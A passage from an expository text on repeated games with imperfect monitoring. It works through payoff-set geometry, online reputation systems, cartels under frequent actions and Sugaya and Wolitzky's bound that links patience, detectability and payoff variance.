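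The proof takes a smooth, rounded set of payoffs just inside the feasible set, and a target payoff on its edge. The partners work today and get (2, 2), which lies a small distance ε outside the rounded set. Because the target is a weighted average of today's payoff and the continuation payoffs, the continuation payoffs must on average lie inside the edge by (1 − δ)ε/δ.

Transfers then move the continuation payoffs parallel to the tangent to the set's edge at the target. Over a small move of length d, the edge curves away from the tangent by about d²/(2r), where r is the edge's radius of curvature. The continuation payoffs stay within the set if this distance is less than the depth at which they started.

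With separate signals, a bad signal for only one partner moves each partner's payoff by (1 − δ)/δ × 3.33. For ε = 0.1 and r = 1, the comparison is:

| δ | Sideways move, d | Depth needed, d²/(2r) | Depth available, (1 − δ)ε/δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.048 | 0.00113 | 0.00101 |
| 0.999 | 0.0047 | 0.000011 | 0.00010 |

At δ = 0.99, the partners have slightly too little room, and at δ = 0.999 they have about nine times as much as they need. When 1 − δ falls to a tenth of its value, the depth available also falls to a tenth, but the depth needed falls to a hundredth. Wolitzky makes the same comparison using distances: incentives require moves proportional to 1 − δ, and the set leaves room for moves proportional to √(1 − δ), which is much larger when δ is close to 1. However close the rounded set is to the efficient frontier, a high enough δ makes every payoff on the set's edge sustainable,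 and by self-generation these are equilibrium payoffs.

If the players can pay each other money, the edge of the payoff set is a straight line and no payoff is lost. This is why the partners who pay each other get exactly (2, 2) at δ = 0.625.

### Restoring rank by mixing

Players can sometimes gain the necessary information by mixing a little. Return to the partnership with a single project that can end in a collapse, a setback or a success, and suppose that collapses are especially common if both partners shirk:

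| Actions | Collapse | Setback | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| One shirks | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Both shirk | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

When both partners work for sure, pairwise full rank fails even though there are enough signals, because shirking by either partner has the same effect. Now suppose partner 2 shirks with a small probability s while partner 1 always works. If partner 1 deviates by shirking, both partners sometimes shirk at once, which never happens when only partner 2 shirks. Partner 1's shirking therefore produces slightly more collapses and slightly fewer setbacks than partner 2's. The rows for the two partners' shirking are no longer identical, and the rank rises to 3 for any s above zero.

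With s = 0.01, deliberate shirking lowers the partners' total payoff by only 0.02, and transfers can supply all the incentives. But the transfers must be very large because the two partners' deviations differ so little. Compared with a success, a collapse must move about 723 units of today's payoff from partner 1 to partner 2, and a setback must move about 639 units from partner 2 to partner 1. With s = 0.1, these transfers fall to about 68 and 66 units, but deliberate shirking lowers the total payoff by 0.2.

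The folk theorem does not need pairwise full rank at the efficient profile, because rank fails only where certain polynomials in the mixing probabilities equal zero. If they are nonzero at one profile, they are also nonzero at profiles arbitrarily close to any other, including the efficient one, so the players can use a nearby profile and lose almost no payoff. According to *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin* (2010), a set of reading notes on the 1994 paper, almost every game has a suitable profile if there are at least as many signals as any two players have actions between them. The inefficiency that Radner and colleagues found depends on having few possible outcomes, since the signal matrix for a project that only succeeds or fails can never have rank 3.

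Cavounidis and colleagues study equilibria that leave almost no room for mixing, so the signals in these equilibria must usually distinguish between the partners without mixing.

### What remains of sensitivity

Fudenberg and Levine describe the conditions of the folk theorem as purely qualitative. If the conditions hold, the limit set of equilibrium payoffs as players become patient is the same however informative the signals are. Suppose each partner's separate signal is bad with probability 0.49 after work and 0.51 after shirking. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, far below the 1.5 that the partners need for any cooperation in a strongly symmetric equilibrium, but very patient partners can still get payoffs arbitrarily close to 2 each.

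At a fixed discount factor, the strength of the signal still matters. With the 0.49/0.51 signals, the payment after a bad signal has to be 1/0.02 = 50 instead of 3.33, and the partners will make it only if δ is at least about 0.96. Without money the requirement on δ is much stricter. 1 − δ has to be about 225 times smaller than with the earlier signals, because the payoff swings are fifteen times as large and the room they need on the curved edge of the payoff set grows with the square of their size.

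With separate 0.35/0.65 signals the payment is again 3.33, but partners who work make it more often than with the 0.1/0.4 signals. This costs nothing extra if they pay in money, but if they pay by moving along a curved edge of the payoff set, the average loss is proportional to the variance of the moves. The variance of a partner's own payments is 1.0 with the 0.1/0.4 signals and about 2.5 with the 0.35/0.65 signals. In both cases it equals one divided by the detectability of shirking. So when players punish by transfer, a rare but very incriminating outcome helps only as much as it raises detectability.

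### One patient player and many short-lived opponents

In some relationships only one side is patient. For example, a shop, a government or an online seller may deal with a stream of people who each appear once. These short-lived players cannot receive a transfer of future payoff, and they always choose their best response to what they expect the patient player to do today.

The half-space method then puts all the weight on the patient player, and the third condition becomes x(y) ≤ 0. Incentives can come only from lowering that player's own payoff after some signals, so the loss from false alarms, g/(l − 1), reappears however patient the player is.

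Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 working paper gives an example. The patient player chooses U or D, and each opponent chooses L, M or R. The first number in each cell is the patient player's payoff:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, −100 |
| D | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

The patient player wants opponents to choose L. They do so only if they expect D with probability between 1/2 and 100/101, because an opponent who is sure of D prefers R. The patient player therefore has to mix U and D, although U gives 2 more than D against L. If later opponents can see the patient player's action, each choice of U can bring a loss of exactly 2 in future payoff while D brings none. The patient player's best payoff is then 2.

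If later opponents see only a report that is wrong 10% of the time, a report of U has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The best payoff then falls to 2 − 2/8 = 1.75, however patient the first player is. If the opponent were also a patient player, the same errors would make no difference in the limit, because the opponent could gain what the first player lost.

### An online seller's reputation

Online marketplaces fit this description well. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) models a long-lived seller on a site like eBay who meets new buyers in every period. After payment, the seller decides whether to make an effort, which costs c. The item turns out bad with probability α if the seller makes the effort and β if not. The buyer leaves a positive or negative rating, and future buyers see how many of the seller's last N ratings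 were negative.

In the best equilibrium, a seller with no negative ratings always makes the effort. Each negative rating lowers the probability of effort, and buyers, who expect this, bid less. Even an honest seller gets some negative ratings, and loses on average

αc / (β − α)

per period compared with a seller who could promise to make the effort and be believed. This is g/(l − 1), with the cost of effort as the deviation gain and β/α as the likelihood ratio. Dellarocas uses the half-space method to prove that no equilibrium does better, even if buyers can see the seller's entire rating history.

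A site that shows only a seller's latest rating can give sellers the same maximum payoff as one that summarises hundreds. Averaging more ratings does not raise this maximum, because the seller chooses effort anew for each sale and only one rating depends on that choice. The published version, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (2005), relates the remaining inefficiency to the chance that honest sellers receive "unfair" bad ratings.

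The model also makes it possible to compare different faults in the ratings. Suppose α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, the seller is very patient, and the site counts a missing rating as positive:

| Ratings | Chance of a negative rating with effort | Without effort | Likelihood ratio | Loss per period | Buyer's value that suffices, as a multiple of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.33c | 11 |
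| Half of dissatisfied buyers do not report | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.33c | 22 |
| 5% of buyers give the wrong rating | 0.14 | 0.41 | 2.9 | 0.52c | 12 |

Missing complaints halve the probability of a complaint both with and without effort, so they don't change the likelihood ratio or the seller's best payoff. But they make each sale less informative, so the seller needs more to lose, and the scheme works only for goods that buyers value highly relative to the cost of effort. Wrong ratings barely change that requirement, but they add false alarms and raise the loss by more than half. Dellarocas concludes that a site should treat a missing rating as a positive one, whereas eBay at the time ignored sales without ratings.

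Sellers who can easily open a new account would escape any punishment by starting over with a clean record. Dellarocas suggests giving newcomers the worst possible rating, so that sellers never gain by opening a new account. This lowers honest newcomers' payoffs, and the loss is smallest when the site shows only the latest rating.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied what happened when ratings on eBay became more accurate. They found that sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate, which should have happened if the main effect had been to drive out bad sellers. They conclude that outcomes improved mainly because the sellers who stayed behaved better, as one would expect if more accurate ratings strengthen a seller's incentive to make an effort.

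## What happens when players act and observe more often

So far, δ has moved closer to 1 because players became more patient, while the signal stayed the same. But δ also rises when players decide more often, because less time passes between periods. Partners who meet every week instead of every quarter discount the next meeting less, but they have only a week's results to judge each other by. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce separated these two effects in their 1991 paper on repeated partnerships, which is also the source of the formula for the best symmetric payoff.

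Let each period last Δ units of time, and let r be the rate at which players discount the future per unit of time. The discount factor between periods is then

δ = e^(−rΔ)

and for short periods 1 − δ is about rΔ. The payoffs in the partnership table are now rates per unit of time, and each partner keeps the same action for a whole period. Shirking for one period gains a partner about rΔ in average discounted payoff. Halving the period halves this gain, while the threat of permanent shirking stays as large as before. Shorter periods would therefore make cooperation easier if the signal stayed the same, but half a period also contains less information.

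As before, let P and Q be the probabilities that the partners' rule punishes them if both work and if one shirks. With the partnership's payoffs, the condition for symmetric cooperation and the resulting payoff are

e^(rΔ) − 1 ≤ 2Q − 3P and v = 2 − 1 / (Q/P − 1)

How P and Q change as Δ shrinks depends on how information arrives. Wolitzky works through three cases with these payoffs, assuming for simplicity that the signal depends only on whether both partners work.

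### Breakdowns

Suppose the project breaks down at random moments, on average once per unit of time if both partners work and four times otherwise. These breakdowns follow a Poisson process. Economists call this the "bad news" case, because a breakdown is evidence of shirking.

In a short period, the chance of a breakdown is about Δ if both work and 4Δ if one shirks, so its likelihood ratio is about 4 however short the period is. With Δ = 0.01, the exact probabilities are 0.00995 and 0.0392, a ratio of 3.94. If the partners punish breakdowns, the condition for cooperation becomes approximately

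rΔ ≤ 2 × 4Δ − 3 × Δ

Every term is proportional to Δ, so Δ cancels, and in the limit the partners can cooperate if r is below 5. As Δ shrinks, their best symmetric payoff approaches 2 − 1/3 = 5/3, the same as with the original 0.1/0.4 signal.

### Successes

Now suppose the only events are successes, such as a new client, which arrive four times per unit of time if both partners work and once otherwise. Economists call this case "good news". A success is strong evidence that both worked, but the partners can use this evidence only by punishing periods without a success, as with the triumphs in the earlier example.

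The probability of no success in a period is e^(−4Δ) if both partners work and e^(−Δ) otherwise, so a period without a success is e^(3Δ) times as likely when someone shirks. When Δ = 1, this likelihood ratio is 20, so such a period is good evidence of shirking. When Δ = 0.1, the ratio is 1.35, below the 1.5 that symmetric cooperation requires. When Δ = 0.01, there is no success in 96% of periods if both work and in 99% if one shirks. If the partners punished such periods, the losses from false alarms would far exceed the gains from cooperation.

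The ratio does not depend on the discount rate r, so strongly symmetric cooperation fails once Δ is below about 0.135, however patient the players are.

### Continuous noise

In the third case, the partners watch output that fluctuates continuously, as if hit by many tiny, independent shocks. The standard model of such noise is Brownian motion. Average output over a period is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 if both work and 0 otherwise, and a variance of 1/Δ. When Δ = 1, this is the normal noise that patient partners could handle by punishing only very low output.

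Shirking lowers average output by √Δ standard deviations, which is only a tenth of a standard deviation at Δ = 0.01. The best test still punishes output below some threshold, but every threshold now has a drawback.

Suppose r = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, and the partners insist on a test with a likelihood ratio above 1.5. They can then punish only when output is at least about 3.9 standard deviations below the mean. Output falls that low about once in 18,000 periods if both work, and shirking for a period raises the probability by about one in 37,000. Even if the punishment takes away the shirker's full payoff of 2, the expected loss from shirking is only 0.00005, while the gain is 0.001.

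The partners could instead choose a higher threshold that deters shirking. Shirking must then raise the chance of punishment by at least 0.0005, and the test that achieves this gives a false alarm in 0.13% of periods. Each false alarm lowers payoffs by 2, so the average loss per period is 0.0026, while a period of mutual work contributes only 0.002. If the periods become a hundred times shorter, each contributes a hundredth as much, but the false alarm rate falls only to about a tenth of its earlier level. The average loss from false alarms is then about twelve times the gain from cooperation.

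Wolitzky proves that the problem has no solution when periods are short enough. Let z be the threshold, measured in standard deviations from the mean when both work, and let φ and Φ be the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Let K be the cost of a punishment in units of today's payoff. Shirking raises the chance of punishment by about √Δ φ(z), so deterrence and a non-negative payoff require

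√Δ φ(z) K ≥ 1 and Φ(z) K ≤ 2

Dividing the first condition by the second gives

√Δ φ(z) / Φ(z) ≥ 1/2

Far below the mean, φ(z)/Φ(z) is approximately −z, so the threshold must be at least roughly 1/(2√Δ) standard deviations below the mean. The normal density at that point shrinks like e^(−1/(8Δ)), much faster than Δ. But the largest available K is v/(1 − δ), which grows only like 1/Δ, so when Δ is small no punishment is large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition.

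The calculation below gives the highest discount rate at which symmetric cooperation is possible if the partners choose the best test for each period length, counting events where there are several:

| Period length, Δ | Breakdowns | Successes | Continuous noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 3.18 | none | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 3.92 | none | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 4.74 | none | 0.00014 |

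Shorter periods help impatient partners who watch for breakdowns, because they can punish sooner. With continuous noise, a medium period length Δ is best. At r = 0.1, the best symmetric payoff is 1.99 with Δ = 6, but 1.90 with Δ = 1, 1.26 with Δ = 0.1 and 0.75 with Δ = 0.05. Cooperation is impossible at Δ = 0.04. It is also impossible at Δ = 11, because the partners are locked into their actions for so long that the gain from shirking for one period exceeds any later punishment.

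### Why detectability misses the difference

For short periods, detectability is about 9Δ for breakdowns, 2.25Δ for successes and Δ for continuous noise. It shrinks in proportion to the length of the period in all three cases, so it does not separate them. Because 1 − δ shrinks at the same rate, the general bound of Sugaya and Wolitzky, the subject of the next section, treats frequent action as a borderline case.

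The size of the constant doesn't determine whether symmetric cooperation survives either. If shirking lowered average output by 3 instead of 1, detectability under continuous noise would also be 9Δ, but symmetric cooperation would still collapse.

Very different signals contribute to detectability:

| Signal | Probability if both work | Likelihood ratio | Contribution to detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
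| Breakdown | Δ | 4 | 9Δ |
| Success | 4Δ | 1/4 | 2.25Δ |
| Output below its usual average | 1/2 | 1 + 0.8√Δ | 0.32Δ |

Detectability squares the likelihood ratio difference, which removes its sign, so evidence that the partners worked counts as much as evidence that one shirked. A common but very weak signal can also contribute as much as a rare and strong one. Players who punish by destroying value need an incriminating signal that has a high likelihood ratio and a probability that falls no faster than Δ, and only the breakdown has both.

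### Making players patient at a fixed period length

The results change if Δ stays fixed and r falls towards zero, which is the limit that folk theorems study. With continuous noise and Δ = 1, the partners can limit punishment to more and more extreme evidence as r falls, and their payoff approaches 2. Breakdowns work in the same way if the partners can count them. A period of length 0.1 contains two or more breakdowns with probability 0.0047 if both work and 0.062 if one shirks, a ratio of 13. If r is below about 1.04, the partners can limit punishment to these periods and get 1.92 each, more than the 5/3 they could get with very short periods. Even more patient partners can wait for three or four breakdowns in a period before punishing.

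Two breakdowns in one period have a probability proportional to Δ², so this option disappears when periods become very short. The best symmetric payoffs therefore depend on which variable goes to zero first:

| Information | r goes to 0 at fixed Δ | Δ goes to 0, then r |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns | 2 | 1.67 |
| Successes | 2 − 1/(e^(3Δ) − 1) if Δ is above 0.135, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Continuous noise | 2 | 0 |

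For patient players, lowering r and shortening the period have opposite effects. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found this for Poisson signals and also studied what happens when players receive information late.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, explain why partners who can act every hour can't recover the better results by pretending to act only once a month and judging each other on the month's total. Their example is two firms that try to keep prices high. Suppose the firms agree to hold their output fixed for two periods and start a price war only if the average price over both is low. Each firm still sees the first period's price. If it is high, a price war is unlikely and the firm can safely overproduce in the second period. If it is low, the firm would rather cut output to avoid the price war. Because each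 firm can adjust later, it produces more from the start. Each firm also expects its rival to help avoid the price war by cutting output after a low price, so it bears only part of the cost of its own overproduction but keeps all the profit.

A single decision maker who could commit to a plan would only benefit from being able to adjust it. Sannikov and Skrzypacz attribute the failure to each firm's reliance on its rival to help repair the damage.

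### Cartels that can adjust output quickly

Their cartel model is a version of Green and Porter's with flexible production. Two firms sell an identical product and, every Δ units of time, choose how fast to supply it. The price depends on their total output plus Brownian noise. As Δ goes to zero, the highest profit in any symmetric equilibrium falls to what the firms would earn by competing in a single period.

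The firms can't tell from a single price which of them overproduced, so they might be expected to gain nothing from treating each other differently. Sannikov and Skrzypacz first consider a natural scheme in which one firm supplies the whole market as a monopolist while the other produces nothing, and they swap roles from time to time. Only the idle firm is tempted to cheat, so the firms agree that a low price keeps the current monopolist in place for longer. But the monopolist now benefits from a low price, and overproduces to cause one.

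The general proof adds up the firms' incentive constraints, as in the partnership with one shared signal. Transfers again cancel out, even if the firms can write binding contracts to pay each other depending on the price. The summed constraint is the same as the one in a symmetric equilibrium with the same total output, where the price gives too many false alarms for collusion to work.

The collapse requires that firms can't tell who cheated, that information arrives continuously, and that firms can react to it quickly. The first condition alone is not enough. Breakdowns in the partnership don't show who shirked, yet the partners can still cooperate.

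In a more realistic version of the model, prices are correlated over time, and anyone looking at the price level can tell whether the firms are colluding. The firms still cannot collude if they act often enough, because each new bit of price information reveals very little about what they did since the last one.

The paper's main illustration is the cartel that sold the amino acid lysine in the 1990s. Its members first tried to agree on a target price, but accused one another when prices were low. They then switched to a system in which a trade association collected each company's sales figures every month, and any company that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less. The figures showed who had oversold, and the purchases moved profit between members without a price war. Because the figures were monthly, each decision also drew on a lot of information.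 The American railway cartel that inspired Green and Porter's model collected its members' market shares too.

The impossibility result covers public equilibria and, according to the paper, one important class of private strategies. Wolitzky notes that in 2014 Rahman showed that firms in this setting can collude in a wider class of equilibria.

### Grouping information and changing its variance

Fudenberg and Levine study short periods in their game with one patient player, to which the partnership's formula also applies. They show that cooperation survives as Δ goes to zero, at a low enough r, if the players can find a test that meets two requirements:

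- The test's likelihood ratio Q/P stays above 1 + g/π, which is 1.5 in the partnership.
- The increase in the chance of punishment, Q − P, shrinks no faster than Δ.

When periods are short, sustaining cooperation requires that punishment be rare while players cooperate, and that deviating make punishment sufficiently more likely to deter it. Punishing every breakdown meets both requirements. Punishing every period without a success fails the first. With continuous noise, punishing only when the signal falls below a very low threshold meets the first requirement and using a higher threshold meets the second, but no threshold meets both.

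The last result depends on the assumption that shirking changes the average of the noisy output but not its variance. If shirking also makes output slightly more volatile, the conclusion reverses, because the partners can punish output that is extreme in either direction. Suppose shirking raises the standard deviation by 10%. Output more than five standard deviations from its average is then about 9.6 times as likely when one partner shirks, and this ratio is the same for every small Δ because both standard deviations change with Δ in the same proportion. As periods get shorter, the partners can use even more extreme output, and their payoff approaches 2 at any discount rate.

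If working makes output more volatile than shirking does, the partners have to punish output that is close to average. The likelihood ratio then cannot exceed the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the standard deviation is twice as high when both work, that limit is 2 and the best payoff approaches 1. If it is less than 1.5 times as high, symmetric cooperation fails.

Fudenberg and Levine call the case of constant variance a "knife-edge". Their argument covers a player with two actions, and they point out that a player with more actions may be able to mix deviations so that the variance looks unchanged.

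Payoffs also depend on whether a period contains many events or at most one. Suppose customers complain 1,000 times per unit of time if both partners work and 2,000 times if one shirks. In a period of length Δ = 0.01, the partners then expect 10 complaints if both work and 20 if one shirks. The probability of 20 or more complaints is 0.0035 if both work and 0.53 if one shirks, about 150 times as high, so the partners can get 1.99 each. If they act so often that they can respond only to single complaints, a complaint is only twice as likely when one shirks, and the payoff falls to 1.

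When there are many complaints, their total looks like a continuous process whose variance rises when someone shirks. The favourable result for such a process applies to periods that are short but still long enough to contain many complaints. *Repeated Games with Frequent Signals* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) develops this point. Sales and prices are made up of separate transactions, so players who looked often enough would see at most one at a time. Different ways of shortening the period can therefore lead to the same limiting distribution of signals but very different equilibria.

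### What continuous information can still do

Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, study two-player games in which information arrives both as Brownian noise and as Poisson events. They show that when periods are short, players gain almost nothing by using Brownian information to destroy value, for example by punishing both at once. Players can use it effectively only to transfer future payoff between them, but they can use Poisson events for either purpose.

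Transfers avoid the problem because their only cost comes from the curved edge of the payoff set, and this cost shrinks at the right rate. Suppose each partner has a separate Brownian signal whose average is 1 higher when that partner works. Its detectability is about Δ, and shirking gains about rΔ, so the smallest variance of a continuation payoff that deters shirking is

(rΔ)² / Δ = r²Δ

Each transfer affects both partners, so the squared distance they move along the edge averages 4r²Δ. If the edge has radius of curvature R, they lose 2r²Δ/R per period. Working today gains them rΔε if their target payoff lies a distance ε inside the payoffs from mutual work. This gain covers the loss if ε is at least 2r/R. Since Δ cancels, the transfers work however short the periods are, and the inefficiency vanishes as r goes to zero. With R = 1 and r = 0.01, the target needs to lie only 0.02 inside the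 payoffs from mutual work.

The best way to use Brownian information is then to change continuation payoffs in proportion to the signal, because the payoff loss from a transfer grows with the square of its size. The same schedule minimises variance at a fixed period length. Players can also ignore the possibility of two Poisson events in the same period, since this is too rare to affect incentives.

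In a 2007 paper, Sannikov had already studied games in which players act continuously and see only Brownian noise. He found that in the best equilibria the players' continuation payoffs move along the edge of the equilibrium set, as in the calculation above. Payoffs can exceed those of the one-period game but fall short of efficiency at a given r. If each player has a separate signal, a folk theorem holds as r goes to zero. By contrast, Faingold and Sannikov found that a long-lived player facing short-lived opponents, who can't receive transfers, gets only what one-period equilibria allow at any discount rate if all the information is Brownian noise with constant variance.

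The 2010 paper compares the types of information in a partnership with slightly different payoffs. Each partner gets 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk, and a partner who shirks alone gets 4 and leaves the other with −1. The signal responds to both partners' effort, but each partner's effort adds slightly less if the other also works. Sannikov and Skrzypacz imagine three businesses:

- A firm with many small customers sees its revenue vary almost continuously. Both partners would need a reward for high revenue in order to work together, so transfers cannot make both work at the same time. The best total comes from having one partner work while the other shirks, which pays 3. By taking turns, very patient partners can average close to 1.5 each.
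- A firm with a few large clients learns about its partners' efforts when it wins a contract. Punishing one partner more than the other gains allows some additional unequal divisions of payoff, but does not make it possible for both to work at once. The partners can still get 1.5 each by taking turns, although good news supports no symmetric cooperation.
- A firm with a steady long-term contract occasionally suffers a costly accident, with a rate of 0.25 if both partners work and 3.25 if one shirks. An accident is 13 times as likely when one shirks. The partners can both work if each loses 2/3 in future payoff after an accident. On average, false alarms cost each of them 1/6 per unit of time, which leaves about 1.83.

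## A general bound from patience, detectability and payoff variance

The limits so far each apply to a particular kind of equilibrium or signal. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a limit that holds in every Nash equilibrium, that is, whenever each player's strategy is optimal given the others'. It covers private as well as public signals:

deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance]

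To deter a tempting deviation, players need patience, signals that respond to the deviation, and payoffs that vary during the game. More of one can make up for less of another, but if any is missing, nothing deters the deviation.

### Average play

The gain, detectability and variance in the bound do not refer to any single period. They refer to the average of play over the whole game, which Sugaya and Wolitzky call the occupation measure. It gives each action profile a the weight

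α(a) = (1 − δ) × [P₁(a) + δP₂(a) + δ²P₃(a) + …]

where P₁(a), P₂(a) and so on are the probabilities that the players choose a in each period. The weights add up to 1, and they determine every player's payoff from the whole game.

In Levin's strategy, the partners work after a good signal and shirk after a bad one. At δ = 0.95, each partner's average payoff is 1.638 out of a possible 2, so average play puts weight 0.819 on mutual work and 0.181 on mutual shirking. A partner who considers shirking in every period gains 1 whenever they should have worked, so the average gain is 0.819. The average detectability is also 0.819, because shirking has a detectability of 1.0 in a working period and changes nothing in a shirking period. A payoff that is 2 with probability 0.819 and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.593. The bound on the average gain is therefore √(19 × 0.819 × 0.593), or about 3.04, well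 above the actual gain of 0.819.

If the partners always worked, the payoff variance would be zero and their play would violate the bound. So private strategies can't give them exactly 2 each either.

### A game in which only a mediator sees the signals

Private signals are hard to analyse because players who have seen different things don't share a common history, so the recursive method doesn't work. Sugaya and Wolitzky avoid this by comparing each game with a "blind" version, in which only a neutral mediator sees the signals. The mediator privately recommends an action to each player at the start of each period and sees the signals at the end, but doesn't see the players' actions.

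The players can sustain any outcome in the blind game that they can sustain in the original game. The mediator can use the signals and past recommendations to simulate what each player would have done in the original game, and recommend that action. Players who see no signals have fewer ways to deviate, so following the recommendations remains optimal. A bound on payoffs in the blind game therefore applies to every game with the same signals, whether everyone sees all of them or each player sees only some. The bound depends on how much the signals reveal in total.

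Because the mediator knows which actions it recommended, detectability at average play is the average of its values at the individual action profiles. In the backup partnership, this is the higher figure a partner gets by considering their own action together with the signal. The bound therefore also covers the two-state machine and other private strategies.

### Why the bound holds

The proof starts with a player who deviates in a single period t and follows the recommendations again afterwards. If the gain is g_t and the detectability is χ²_t, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used earlier gives the least variance that the signal of period t must add to the player's continuation payoff:

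added variance ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ]² × g_t² / χ²_t

The next step follows this variance from period to period. Let W_t be the player's expected continuation payoff at the start of period t, and U_t the expected payoff in that period, both given everything that has happened so far. W_t is a weighted average of U_t, with weight 1 − δ, and the expected value of W_{t+1}, with weight δ. The variance of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the variances. Rearranging this and including the variance from the new signal gives

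Var(W_{t+1}) ≥ [Var(W_t) − (1 − δ)Var(U_t)] / δ + added variance

This works like a debt that carries interest. Each signal adds to it, it grows by a factor of 1/δ per period, and only variation in the payoffs that the player actually receives can pay it down. Because payoffs are bounded, the debt can't grow forever. Adding up all periods, weighted by discounting, gives

average of Var(U_t) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ × average of (g_t² / χ²_t)

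The last step replaces these averages over periods with the gain and detectability at average play. The ratio g²/χ² is convex, so its average is at least as large as the ratio computed from the average gain and average detectability. For example, if the gain is 1 in half of the periods and 0 in the others, and detectability is always 1, the average ratio is 0.5, while the ratio of the averages is 0.25. The payoff variance at average play is also at least as large as the average variance within periods, because it includes differences between periods. Therefore

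payoff variance ≥ (1 − δ)/δ × gain² / detectability

which is the bound in another form.

### Where the square root comes from

Earlier papers bounded incentives separately at each history. After any history, the signal can at most move a player's continuation payoff across its whole range, which gives a bound proportional to δ/(1 − δ). The new bound is proportional to the square root of δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.99, this factor is about 9.9, compared with 99 in the earlier bound.

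The weaker limit is correct for a single period. Players could make today's incentives very strong by agreeing that all later play depends on today's signal. But if today's signal determines all later play, tomorrow's signal can't also determine it. Players therefore can't have such strong incentives in every period, and the new bound is lower because it is based on their average strength.

*Repeated Games with Many Players* offers an intuition based on performance reviews. Suppose the partners count bad signals over a long stretch and punish each other if there are too many. The review must come soon enough to matter, so it should cover about 1/(1 − δ) periods. With δ = 0.99 and a bad signal in one period in ten, the count over 100 periods has a standard deviation of 3, so one more bad signal changes the outcome at most about 13% of the time. With δ = 0.9999 and a review every 10,000 periods,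 the standard deviation is 30 and one more bad signal changes the outcome at most about 1.3% of the time. The gain from shirking once is now a hundred times smaller relative to what is at stake, but shirking is also ten times less likely to affect the result, so incentives are only ten times stronger.

### A prisoner's dilemma with weak signals

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. Each player has a separate signal that matches their action with probability q. The detectability of defecting instead of cooperating is

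(2q − 1)² / [q(1 − q)]

which is 0.167 for an accuracy of 0.6 and 0.040 for 0.55.

Consider the deviation of always defecting. If a player is supposed to cooperate in a share c of periods, the average gain is c and the average detectability is c times the figure above. Squaring the bound and dividing by c leaves

c ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (2q − 1)² / [q(1 − q)] × payoff variance

In this game, the players' average payoff w equals the average of their two cooperation rates. For a given w of at least 0.5, payoffs vary most if the players mix mutual cooperation with taking turns exploiting each other. The variance is then (1 − w)(4 + w). At δ = 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, the factors in front of the variance multiply to 1.5, so w can't exceed about 0.88. Lowering the accuracy to 0.55 reduces the product to 0.364 and the upper bound on w to about 0.63.

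The paper's simplified formula gives slightly lower limits, about 0.87 and 0.5, but the last step of its derivation contains an algebra error. It concludes from x ≤ c(1 − x) that x is at most 1 − 1/c, when the correct limit is c/(1 + c). The difference is negligible for patient players with good signals.

The limits on the average payoff for several discount factors are:

| Accuracy of signals | Detectability | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
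|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Cooperation becomes impossible once δ/(1 − δ) times detectability falls to 0.2. At accuracy 0.55, this happens when δ is below about 0.83.

These are upper bounds, and the players' payoffs may be well below them. With accuracy 0.6, no signal has a likelihood ratio above 1.5, and strongly symmetric cooperation in this game needs a ratio above 2. Players who can only be punished together therefore get 0 at every δ, although the bound allows 0.88 at δ = 0.9. They would have to transfer payoffs between them to come near the bound.

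### When patience and detectability are enough

Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse for public signals that track each player separately. It promises any payoffs that lie more than a chosen distance inside the set of feasible payoffs that improve on the equilibria of the one-period game. For each game and distance, there is a number k such that perfect public equilibria can reach all these payoffs if two conditions hold:

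- At every action profile, every deviation has a detectability of more than k(1 − δ).
- Every signal has a probability of more than k(1 − δ) at every action profile.

The same k works for all signals of this kind, so the signals can become noisier as players become more patient, as happens when players act more often. In the classical folk theorem, the signals stay fixed and the required patience can depend on the signal structure.

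The condition on rare signals is there because a signal with probability p that moves the continuation payoff by m adds pm² to its variance. With the least variance that deters a deviation, this limits m to

(1 − δ)g / [δ√(p × χ²)]

If p and χ² are both above k(1 − δ), the move in continuation payoffs is smaller than g/(δk), so when k is large, every reward and punishment is small enough for the players to deliver.

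The angry letter from earlier fails this condition. At δ = 0.95, its detectability of 0.98 is about twenty times 1 − δ, almost the same as for the original bad signal. But its probability when both partners work is only 0.002 times 1 − δ, so it requires a larger punishment than the partners can deliver.

Payoffs also depend on whether signals show who deviated, which the bound does not take into account. In the original partnership at δ = 0.95, the bound allows each partner about 1.99, but the shared signal keeps their average payoff in public equilibria at or below 1.67 at every δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the converse to signals that aren't separate, provided any two players' deviations differ by some margin η and 1 − δ is smaller than a constant times η².

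### What the constants leave open

Together, the two results show that cooperation fails if detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ and can succeed if it is much larger, at least with separate signals. They don't settle the wide range in between, because the constant in the bound is much smaller than the constant in the converse.

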